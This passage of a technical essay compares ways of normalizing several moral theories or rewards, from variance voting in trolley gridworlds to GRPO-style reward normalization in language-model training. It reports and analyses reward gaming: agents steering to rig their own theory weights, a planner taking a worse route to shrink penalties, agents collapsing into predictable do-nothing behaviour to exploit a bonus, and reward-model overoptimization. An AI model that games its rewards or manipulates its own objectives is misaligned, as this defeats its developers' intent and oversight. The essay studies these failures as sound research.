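The experiments use small grids on which a trolley moves one square per step towards X people. The agent can walk up, down, left or right. If the agent is on a switch when the trolley reaches a fork, the trolley turns onto another track and hits one bystander. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, and deontology counts only the harm the agent causes.

Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant once, for 10 million steps. In every episode they drew new credences and a value of X between 1 and 10. After every 500,000 steps they mapped the agent's choices for 90,000 combinations of credence and X.

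In the basic trolley problem, the theory with more credence won under Nash voting whether one person or ten stood on the track, because each theory used its whole voting budget on its preferred action. When an episode contained two trolley problems and the number of people on the second track was unknown, the voters saved some of their budget if little was at stake in the first. Under variance voting, the outcome depended on the stakes even in the basic problem.

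Treating the whole episode as a single choice gives a rough estimate of the credence in utilitarianism at which the agent should flip the switch. If X is the number of people on the track, the gap between the two actions is always 1 under deontology and X − 1 under utilitarianism. Averaged over X from 1 to 10, the standard deviation is 0.5 for deontology and 2.6 for utilitarianism. The agent should then flip the switch if its credence in utilitarianism is above 84% with two people on the track, 57% with five and 37% with ten.

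Another grid tests compromise by letting the agent push a large man in front of the trolley or divert it onto two people.

| Action | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert onto two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

Nash voting never diverted the trolley, apart from small artifacts, because the theory with more credence could always impose its favourite action. Variance voting diverted it whenever the credences were fairly close. In the single-choice approximation with five people on the track, the agent diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is between 31% and 80%. With ten people, the lower limit falls to 14%.

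Ecoffet and Lehman tested whether tactical voting caused the lack of compromise by training Nash voters that didn't know their opponent's values. These agents sometimes diverted the trolley, which supports that explanation, though their training was unstable.

The evidence is thin. Each result is a plot from a single run, and where training didn't settle, the researchers picked the plot they judged closest to the equilibrium. Variance voting was unstable only in the problem with the guard, whereas Nash voting was unstable in several and never settled on two compromise problems in a row. With two theories and two or three outcomes, one can calculate by hand what variance voting should do, so the experiments mainly show that an agent can learn it.

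### An action that neither theory would take

In another variant, the agent can also trigger a doomsday, which has a value of −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. Neither theory ever favours this option, but adding it made the variance-voting agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously flipped the switch.

Suppose the only state is one with five people on the track. Without the doomsday action, the utilitarian values are −1 for switching and −5 for doing nothing, with a standard deviation of 2. The deontological values are −1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Dividing each theory's values by its standard deviation makes both gaps 2, so the agent switches if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. Adding the doomsday action raises the standard deviations to 140 and 4.5. The utilitarian gap shrinks to 0.029 and the deontological gap to 0.222, so the agent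 switches only if its credence in utilitarianism is above about 89%.

The same happens when the variance is an average over X from 1 to 10.

| People on the track | Credence needed to switch, no doomsday | Credence needed, with doomsday |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 97% |
| 5 | 57% | 89% |
| 10 | 37% | 78% |

The shift comes from how badly each theory rates the doomsday relative to its other concerns. Squaring doesn't cause it, since all six normalization rules give a figure between 87% and 89% in the one-state case. If the deontological value were −75 instead of −10, the credence needed would stay at 50%. So the decision about the switch depends on a number that no one would otherwise need to get right, because the agent never triggers the doomsday.

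Nash voting gave the same answers with and without the doomsday action, because a tactical voter does not need to vote against an action that nobody supports.

Deleting every option that is worse under all theories would solve this case, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that the doomsday would return in full if a third theory with even a tiny credence favoured it. One could instead weight each option by the credence of the theories that rank it first, as in the random-dictator lottery. Suppose the third theory has a credence of 0.1% and the other two share the rest equally. The doomsday then has a probability of only 0.1%, but the utilitarian standard deviation still rises from 2 to 9.6, and the deontological vote outweighs the utilitarian one by about four to one.

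Ecoffet and Lehman also mention measuring variance over only the actions that the current policy takes, but they leave this to future work. Taken literally, this fails because their agent takes a single action in each state, so there would be no variance across actions to measure.

In the grid, the effect also depends on the agent's route. Qᵢ(s, a) assumes that the agent returns to its usual policy after taking action a. A step towards the doomsday button from two squares away therefore barely lowers Qᵢ, because the agent would then turn back. The −300 enters the variance only in states where the next move can trigger the doomsday, so the utilitarian vote weakens only if the route passes beside the button.

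### A loop between policy and weights

The agent's policy determines which states it visits, and therefore the variances. The variances set the theories' weights, which in turn determine the policy. This loop is harmless if the variances converge, because Variance-SARSA then amounts to ordinary SARSA with one reward, the weighted sum of all the theories' choice-worthiness. Ecoffet and Lehman prove that the agent then never takes an action if another is at least as good under every theory and better under one. The proof relies on each theory having the same weight for every action. *Accounting for Context* drops this condition by letting credences differ between actions. For example, a firefighting robot gives less weight to utilitarianism when evaluating a room if it can't predict the consequences.

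The variances don't always converge. The appendix to *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* describes an agent with equal credence in two theories, called A and B here. It can go left, to a room worth 0 under A and 100 under B, or right, to a room worth 100 under A and 0 under B. Each room also offers an action that is worse under both theories. The published variances imply that this action is worse by 4 under A and 20 under B in the left room, and by 20 under A and 4 under B in the right room.

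If the agent goes left, it visits the starting point and the left room equally often. At the starting point the variance is 2,500 under both theories. In the left room it is 4 under A and 100 under B, so the average variance is 1,252 for A and 1,300 for B. Theory A has the smaller divisor, so its vote for going right (1.41) is slightly stronger than B's vote for going left (1.39). The agent switches to going right, which gives B the smaller divisor. B's vote for going left then wins, so the agent switches back, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

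An agent that went each way half the time would have equal variances and no reason to change. Ecoffet and Lehman outline an algorithm, Variance-PG, that could learn such a random policy. They conjecture that it always converges, but they didn't run it.

Exchanging the costs in the example, so that the bad action in the left room costs 20 under A and 4 under B, produces the opposite problem. Going left now weakens A, the theory that objects to going left, and going right weakens B, so the agent's behaviour reinforces whichever choice it starts with. If the larger cost is 1,000 instead of 20, an agent that goes left will keep doing so until its credence in A passes 91%, and one that goes right will keep doing so until its credence in B passes 91%. Two agents with the same theories, credences and surroundings could therefore behave in opposite ways permanently because of an accident early in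 training.

Current multi-objective methods contain similar loops. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents with several objectives, scales each objective by the best value the agent has reached so far, and warns that training can become unstable as that value changes. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes value estimates depend on the weights on the objectives, since those weights change which states the agent visits. Ecoffet and Lehman had earlier done this with credences, training a network to predict each theory's variance from the agent's credences so that a designer could change them without retraining.

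### Could the agent gain by steering?

An agent that can raise or lower a theory's variance by choosing where to go might do so on purpose, but Variance-SARSA as published gives it no reason to. The divisors change only as training proceeds, the credences stay fixed within an episode, and the formula for choosing actions treats the divisors as constants.

That protection depends on training details. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) studies learners whose own behaviour changes the data they receive, such as a recommendation system that changes its users. It calls an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive didn't exist, and warns that changing the algorithm or the training regime can reveal it.

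One such change would let the agent keep updating its divisors over a long life, with action values that correctly predict later votes. Suppose it has 60% credence in theory A and 40% in theory B, and expects ten disputes in which the gap is 1 under each theory. Before the disputes, it may also receive evidence that reverses these credences. It could first walk past a hazard that B rates at −100 and A ignores. This would raise B's standard deviation from 0.5 to 15 and leave A's at about 0.5, so B would need a credence of 97% to win any dispute.

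The walk has no penalty, and it guarantees that A wins even if the evidence turns against it. A's expected gain equals B's expected loss, so A, the 60% theory, wins the vote and the agent takes the walk. A leading theory can thus make its lead permanent before the evidence arrives. Ecoffet and Lehman raise a related worry, which they did not test, that under Nash voting a theory might create high-stakes situations for its rivals to exhaust their budgets.

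A planner that compares whole policies, scoring each with the divisors that policy produces, would behave even worse. Suppose that flipping the switch harms one person and gives divisors of 2 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology. A slower route past the doomsday button harms two people but raises the divisors to 140 and 4.5. With equal credences, the direct route scores −1.25 and the slower one −0.23. The planner would take the slower route, although it is worse by 1 under both theories, because the larger divisors shrink the penalty for harm.

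This comparison is meaningless because adding 10 to every value leaves both theories' preferences unchanged but changes the scores to 11.25 for the direct route and 0.92 for the slower one. Adding a constant makes no difference to variance voting only when all the options share the same divisor. An agent should therefore use the same divisor for all the plans it is comparing.

Accepting a loss under every theory to shift the scales has a counterpart in research on learning objectives. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, imagine a child who will become a banker or a doctor depending on which parent she asks. Becoming a banker earns her a reward of 10 by a banker's standard, and becoming a doctor earns her 1 by a doctor's. If she knows that her mother will say banker and her father doctor, she can choose her values by choosing whom to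 ask.

Suppose asking her mother also lowers her reward by 5. She still prefers to ask her mother, since she gets 5 as a banker instead of 1 as a doctor. But asking her father would have been better by 5 whichever reward she judged by. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change what it expects to learn, and uninfluenceable if what it learns depends only on facts about the environment.

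They apply these terms to the probabilities of reward functions. Under variance voting, a theory's weight is its credence divided by its standard deviation, so an agent whose behaviour affects the standard deviation can rig the weights even if the credences are uninfluenceable.

### Freezing the divisor

A designer could stop updating the divisors when training ends. The weights would then be constant, so the agent would in effect maximize a single reward and have no reason to act to influence its weights. A nearby doomsday button would also not change how it chose between the switch and doing nothing.

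However, freezing the divisors doesn't make them good ones. In the example that never settles, divisors frozen while the agent is going left will make it go right forever, so it will always act on weights that describe behaviour it no longer shows. In the self-confirming version, freezing preserves whichever behaviour happened to come first.

An agent that anticipates the freeze also has a stronger reason to steer before it, because the result will be permanent. A divisor measured during training may be far too small for outcomes that come later, which allows the utility function it scales to dominate the others, as with any reference distribution that omits an outcome.

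To prevent steering, the divisor must be one that the agent's choices could never have influenced. The states must come from a fixed source, such as a default policy or a record of other people's behaviour. The values at those states must also be fixed, because Qᵢ(s, a) depends on what the agent does afterwards, so a designer would have to calculate them for the default policy. This brings back the difficulties of choosing a reference in advance, since the default policy may never reach the states that the agent will visit.

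In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) offer a reference that depends only on the environment, not on what the agent is currently doing. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, so the set of all possible policies forms a geometric solid. One way to score a policy for a person is by the share of the solid's volume made up of policies she likes less. Rescaling her reward function doesn't change the score.

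The score depends on options that nobody wants. In the one-state trolley problem with a doomsday, the solid is a triangle whose corners are the three actions. The share of the triangle that is worse than doing nothing is 98.7% under utilitarianism, and the share worse than switching is 90% under deontology. Weighting these scores by credence makes switching better than doing nothing only if the credence in utilitarianism is above 88%, compared with 50% without the doomsday. Range normalization also gives 88%.

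Other researchers avoid the loop by ranking moral considerations instead of weighing them. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides 98 trolley-style test environments in which a designer ranks norms by priority. Each norm's score lies between 0 and 1, and the ranking determines the weights. In one two-norm environment, the higher norm has a weight of 200 and the lower a weight of 1, so a gain of 0.01 on the higher norm outweighs any possible gain on the lower.

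In that environment, doing nothing leads to five deaths, flipping a switch to three, and pushing a bystander to one. Flipping the switch scores highest if avoiding personal harm ranks above minimizing deaths, and pushing the bystander does if the order is reversed. The agent's behaviour can't alter these weights, but they also don't let a designer express a credence of 60%.

The scores still need a scale, so the designer divides the number of deaths by five. If the designer divided by 300 instead, to accommodate a doomsday action, saving one life would add only 0.67 to the weighted total, less than the 1 that a push subtracts. Avoiding a push would then outweigh saving one life, even though minimizing deaths ranks higher.

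Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, use no shared scale. They cite Ecoffet and Lehman's voting method, but replace credences with a ranking of theories that allows ties. Their planner evaluates each decision in hindsight from every possible outcome. An outcome counts against the chosen action if it violates a theory that another action's outcome respects, and the chosen action was more likely than the other to violate that theory. The planner picks the action with the lowest probability of this justified regret.

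The test case is a diabetic, Hal, who has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla without permission. If he waits, he has a 40% chance of surviving each hour, and so a 16% chance of surviving the two hours until his next delivery. If he takes hers, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 30% chance that one of them dies and a 10% chance that both die. A utilitarian theory ranks his options by expected deaths, and a theory of duties ranks them by whether he steals. The planner never converts a theft into a number of deaths.

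## Normalizing several learned rewards in current training

Developers who train language models on several rewards also have to put them on a common scale, and many do it by dividing by a standard deviation. A reward here is a score for a whole answer. It can come from a program, such as one that runs code against tests, or from a reward model, a neural network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so when a developer adds several scores, their scales affect what the model learns.

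### Rival estimates and parts of a whole

The rewards in an ensemble are rival estimates of one target. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed. They combined the scores R₁ to R₅ for each answer in three ways:

- Mean: the average of the scores.
- Worst case: the lowest score.
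- Uncertainty-weighted: the average minus λ times the variance of the scores across the five models, where λ sets the size of the penalty.

Such models have nearly the same unit. In the usual form of this training, if one answer scores 1 point higher than another, the model predicts a 73% chance that people prefer it. But adding a constant to all of one model's scores leaves its predictions unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. Moving it doesn't affect how the mean ranks answers, but it can change how the other two rules rank them. Suppose two models give answer X the scores 3 and 1 and give answer Y the scores 2 and 2. The worst-case rule prefers Y. If the second model's scores all rise by 5, the rule prefers X.

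When several rewards are summed, each measures part of one target. A developer may want code that is correct, short and well formatted, and no single reward measures all of that. The weights set how much each part matters and don't represent uncertainty about which reward is right.

Value hypotheses are like the models in an ensemble in that the agent thinks one of them is right and averages over them, but like separate objectives, they often have no common unit. Work on sums of objectives is therefore the better guide to choosing a divisor, while work on ensembles shows what happens when an optimizer works on an average of fallible scores. The penalty for disagreement used with ensembles doesn't suit value hypotheses, because their disagreement need not come from an error. When five models trained on the same data disagree about an answer, some of them must be wrong, probably because the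 answer is unlike the data. Average and total utilitarianism disagree about most populations even when both are applied correctly.

### The reference behind each divisor

In the table below, r is a reward, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation over the answers in the last column.

| Method | Normalized reward | Implicit reference distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed calibration set | (r − μ)/σ | A fixed collection of prompts and answers |
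| Batch | (r − μ)/σ | The current model's answers to all the prompts in one training step |
| Running statistics | (r − μ)/σ, with μ and σ updated at each step | Answers from past versions of the model, often with recent ones counting more |
| Group | (r − μ)/σ | The current model's answers to one prompt |
| Expert return | r/\|J\|, where J is the total reward an expert's policy earns | One policy, compared with zero |

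Group normalization is a narrow rule because every prompt gets its own divisors. The batch method pools answers to different prompts, so it has the same problem as pooling valley and hospital options. A reward that varies with the difficulty of the prompt loses influence to one that doesn't, such as a check on formatting. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses batch z-scores for two bonus rewards and adds each to its main reward with a weight of 0.1.

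Normalization can also use only part of a fixed set at a time. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains on recorded behaviour and normalizes each objective by its range over recordings made under similar priorities. The same raw reward can then get different normalized values depending on the recorded agent's priorities.

An older method divides each reward function by an expert's return. In *MORAL*, Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022) learned a reward function from each expert's demonstrations, along with a policy that imitates the expert. They divided each reward function by the absolute value of its imitating policy's return. This return doesn't measure spread, and it changes when a constant is added to the reward. Suppose an expert's policy earns 10 over 50 steps and another policy earns 0. Adding 1 to the reward at every step changes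 no preference between them, but the returns become 60 and 50, and the expert's normalized lead drops from 1 to 0.17.

The error mattered less in *MORAL* because the weights on the rewards came from a person's choices between pairs of recorded episodes. Normalization only kept one answer from ruling out too many possible weights at once. In a small simulated emergency, 25 answers were enough to produce an agent that rescued everyone and still spent time fighting a fire. A person who can make such comparisons already has an exchange rate between the rewards, but someone who is uncertain between moral theories without a common unit does not.

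### Normalizing the sum or each reward

Group normalization became common through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt. With several rewards, the usual practice is to add them up into a total R for each answer and compute

A = (R − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

within the group. The result A, called the advantage, determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that answer.

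Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, work from NVIDIA, normalize each reward separately and then add:

A = w₁·(r₁ − μ₁)/σ₁ + w₂·(r₂ − μ₂)/σ₂ + …

A final step rescales the advantages over the whole batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. With credences as the weights, the method would be narrow variance voting over the answers the model produced. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as an option in TRL, a widely used training library. *ABot-OCR Technical Report* (2026) applies it to a system that reads documents, with weights of 1.0 for text, 0.8 each for formulas and tables, and 0.5 for structure.

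Liu and colleagues, who divide by n − 1 when computing the variance, illustrate the difference with groups of two answers and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. In one group the better answer earns one reward, so the totals are 0 and 1. In another it earns both, so the totals are 0 and 2. Normalizing the sum gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both groups, so the advantages no longer show that one answer earned both rewards. Normalizing each reward separately before summing gives ±0.71 in the first group and ±1.41 in the second.

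Liu and colleagues' other example is mistaken. Three answers earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so every total is 1 and the summed method gives advantages of zero. They claim that separate normalization gives non-zero advantages. But each reward equals 1 minus the other, so their standard deviations are equal. With equal weights, the z-scores cancel and the advantages are still zero.

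Separate normalization does distinguish answers with equal totals if the rewards have different spreads, a point that *BalCapRL* (2026) makes in general form for image captioning. Suppose a group has four answers:

| Answer | Correct | Well formatted | Advantage, sum normalized | Advantage, each normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
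| D | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

Answer A beats B because one answer in four is correct while half are well formatted, so correctness has the smaller standard deviation and normalization gives it more weight. If C had been correct and badly formatted, B would have beaten A. The ranking of A and B therefore depends on the other answers the model produced, as narrow rules generally allow.

### How the two methods compare in training

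Liu and colleagues first tested the methods on tool calling, in which a model has to call the right software function with the right arguments. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps, five times each, with one reward for correctness and one for format. On a public benchmark, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 17.9% before training to 32.8% with separate normalization and 30.2% with summed normalization. It followed the format in 80.7% of cases with separate normalization and 76.3% with summed normalization. For the 3-billion-parameter model, separate normalization had a smaller lead of 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 points in format.

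They then trained three models to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens (roughly word fragments). Across five benchmarks, separate normalization produced fewer overlong answers in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, tied in one and less accurate in four. The largest accuracy gain was on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, where the smallest model scored 29.4%, against 23.1% with the other method. But all three models had scored higher on AIME before training, so the length limit reduced accuracy under both methods.

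*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports a test by a different group, which was promoting a third method. The group trained four coding models on seven rewards and averaged the share of problems solved over four benchmarks.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Sum normalized | Each normalized | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.84% | 25.96% | 25.95% | 28.05% |
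| 1.5 billion | 32.48% | 35.59% | 35.40% | 36.39% |
| 3 billion | 41.93% | 43.29% | 43.41% | 45.56% |
| 7 billion | 47.64% | 47.28% | 48.88% | 51.49% |

Normalizing each reward separately made almost no difference except for the largest model. CorrGRPO did best throughout, but it doesn't change the balance between rewards, because it keeps the raw sum of rewards as the numerator and changes only the divisor. The variance of that sum is the total of the rewards' variances and covariances, so one large reward can determine it. In an example from Hu and colleagues, one of three rewards accounts for 91% of the total. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations, which have no units. This multiplies every advantage within a prompt by the same number, which changes how much each prompt counts in training. A reward whose values are ten times as large still counts ten times as much, so CorrGRPO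 doesn't address how an agent should balance several value hypotheses.

### When the weights already mean something

Some developers object to normalizing rewards separately because they chose the raw weights deliberately. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), a report on agents that operate phones, notes that separate scaling changes the effective weights and can change which attempt ranks highest. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of training logs, records four attempts at separate normalization, none of which beat a baseline that kept correctness dominant. It attributes the first result to the correctness signal being diluted across five rewards. These attempts are weak evidence, since one was unstable and another ran out of memory.

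Other comparisons favour normalization. *Two is better than one* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on two rewards, one of them the model's certainty about its own answers. When the rewards were normalized separately, accuracy on school mathematics problems reached 73.0% and held. When they were summed first and then normalized, accuracy peaked early and declined, because the reward with the larger spread dominated the total. *Sample Efficient Generative Molecular Optimization with Joint Self-Improvement* (2026) found that, in a search for drug-like molecules, adding z-scores gave more hits over ten runs than either of two range-based methods.

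These results fit the advice of MacAskill and colleagues to divide hypotheses by the same number if they share a unit. If a developer has decided that correctness matters three times as much as brevity, normalizing the two rewards separately overrides that ratio. This problem doesn't arise when a developer adds certainty scores to formatting checks, because there is no established ratio between them.

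Equal scales also don't give objectives equal influence if one is easier than another. In the mathematics experiments, both methods reached nearly the maximum score for length within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. Cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. Rewarding brevity only in correct answers worked better. With separate normalization, this change raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Rewarding brevity this way gives correctness a form of strict priority, which suits a developer who knows what matters most. Like the ranked norms in *MoralityGym*, however, it doesn't account for credences.

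### Correlated rewards

If several rewards measure nearly the same thing, their sum counts it several times. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that rewards for mathematics and code can correlate with length. The paper removes this overlap by whitening, which transforms the normalized rewards so that they are uncorrelated. In the version that *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses, the weights w become Σ^(−1/2)·w, where Σ is the matrix of correlations between the rewards.

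Whitening can give a reward a negative weight, so that training favours lowering it when the others stay fixed. This effect is large enough to rule out whitening for value hypotheses. If an agent has credences of 90% and 10% in two hypotheses whose normalized values have a correlation of 0.9, whitening changes their weights from 0.9 and 0.1 to 1.63 and −0.90. Between two options that are equally good under the first hypothesis, the agent would then choose the one that is worse under the second. Credences don't need whitening's correction for correlation, because an agent that splits a view into two similar versions also splits its credence between them.

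### Nearly constant rewards

Normalization divides a reward that hardly varies by a very small number. Suppose four answers score 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81. The standard deviation is 0.0043, so the last answer has a z-score of 1.73 and the others −0.58. One correct answer and three wrong ones would get the same z-scores, even though the difference of 0.01 here may be noise.

Most formulas add a constant ε to the divisor, but it rarely helps. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) relies on it to stabilize rewards that are nearly constant. But a typical value, used in Variance-SARSA, is one millionth, which is far too small to matter in the example. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum squared error in estimating a training update is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward, other things being equal. Reducing the standard deviation to a tenth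 therefore makes that minimum a hundred times as large.

Normalizing only the sum doesn't prevent the problem. If two objectives trade off almost exactly, their total is nearly constant and the shared divisor shrinks. The same happens if the main reward is constant within a group. Wang (2026) studied this second case in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, in agents that perform household tasks in a text simulation.

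Success paid 10. At each step, the agent also predicted what it would observe next, and it earned 0.1 times the improvement in its accuracy since the step before. Over an episode these bonuses could add up to at most 0.1. But early in training all the attempts in a group often failed, so the bonus supplied most of the variation. Let s be an attempt's total improvement in accuracy and λ the coefficient, here 0.1. The normalized bonus is then

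λ·(s − mean of s) / (λ × standard deviation of s),

and λ cancels. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the largest advantages were between 7 and 9 each time. Success ended at 0% or 1%. All eleven runs that kept both the bonus and the standard deviation collapsed, and in the household tasks the agents settled into behaviour that they could predict almost perfectly and that accomplished nothing. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation brought success back to the level of agents trained without the bonus.

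This is a single-author preprint that tested models of up to 8 billion parameters. Amplification alone wasn't enough to cause a collapse. Healthy runs applied the same normalization to a penalty for invalid actions, and a control with random noise led Wang to conclude that collapse also requires the agent to be able to exploit the signal.

Liu and colleagues had found the opposite when they stopped dividing by the standard deviation in tool calling. Accuracy stayed close to that from normalizing the summed reward, but the share of correctly formatted answers fell to 0%. A possible explanation for both results is that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges a small reward in groups where nothing else varies, which helps if the small reward is for formatting and does harm if it can be exploited.

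In a single decision, it is reasonable to let a minor hypothesis break a tie when the main hypothesis is indifferent. In training this does harm, because an update on a prompt where little is at stake also changes the model's behaviour on prompts where a lot is at stake. An agent that learns one policy for many situations therefore has a practical reason to avoid divisors computed over a narrow reference distribution.

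Once the model succeeds on most tasks, *Qwen-Planner-Agent* sets a floor of √(p(1 − p)) on the divisor, where p is the success rate at which this stage of training begins. If p is 90%, the floor is 0.3. In the example with scores of 0.80 and 0.81, this floor would shrink the best answer's lead from 2.3 standard deviations to 0.03.

### Statistics that drift

A success-or-failure reward with success rate p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the reward by its standard deviation over a batch makes the gap between success and failure 2 when p is 50%, 3.3 when it is 90% and 10 when it is 99%. If the reward is for short answers, each remaining long answer counts about five times as much once the model's success rate has risen from 50% to 99%, although the developer never changed the weight. The trolley agents showed the same loop between policy and variance.

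Running statistics smooth the drift. The work on decorrelated rewards keeps a running estimate of the correlations because they shift as the model changes, and updates it with an exponential average that gradually reduces the weight of old data. The average lags behind the model. If the length reward goes from 50% to 99% within 100 steps and the average covers several hundred, the divisor stays too large, and long answers count for less than they would if it reflected current behaviour. The molecule search computes its mean and spread from every evaluation so far, so its divisors depend on the path the search took. A fixed calibration set avoids drift, but its divisors are based on answers that the model may no longer give.

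### Scores outside the calibration set

Training also moves the model towards answers unlike any in the calibration set, and a reward model may be badly wrong about them. Suppose five reward models each have a standard deviation of 1 on the set. Three ordinary answers score 0 under all of them. The model being trained produces a fourth answer that one reward model mistakenly scores at 20 and the other four score at −1. This answer has the highest average, 3.2. Normalization limits how extreme an answer's score can be based on its probability under the reference distribution, but this answer has probability zero there, so the limit doesn't apply.

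The worst-case rule scores the odd answer at −1, and the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 0.5 scores it at about −32, so both reject it. Normalizing each model's scores within the group of four also works. The rarity limit applies within the group, so no z-score can exceed 1.5 (with a divisor of three instead of four in the variance). The faulty model gives the odd answer 1.5 and each of the others gives it −1.5, so it averages −0.9, while the ordinary answers average 0.3. Normalization reduces the faulty model's influence to one vote in five, but it would do the same to a model that correctly judged an answer to be extraordinarily good or bad.

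Coste and colleagues tested the ensemble rules against a much larger "gold" reward model that stood in for human judgement. They mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons to imitate human disagreement, then sampled up to 12,500 answers per prompt and picked the one with the highest score. As the number of sampled answers grew, the gold score eventually declined under the mean but not under the other two rules. All three rules ended well above the average result for a single reward model, by up to about 75%.

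When the scores were used to train a model instead of to select among its answers, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the starting model eliminated it. Training with a single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which hurt performance. The penalty keeps answers close to those the reward models learned from, so the reference distribution still describes the model's answers.

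An agent with value hypotheses could use the same penalty, since it requires no comparison between hypotheses. The worst-case rule is harder to transfer because it has no definite meaning across hypotheses with no common zero. Even if a designer picks a zero, the rule ignores credence, so a hypothesis with a credence of one in a million can rule out an option. The rule is better suited to uncertainty about a single hypothesis. A designer could train several reward models for each hypothesis, take a cautious estimate within each set, and then normalize the hypotheses and weigh them against one another.
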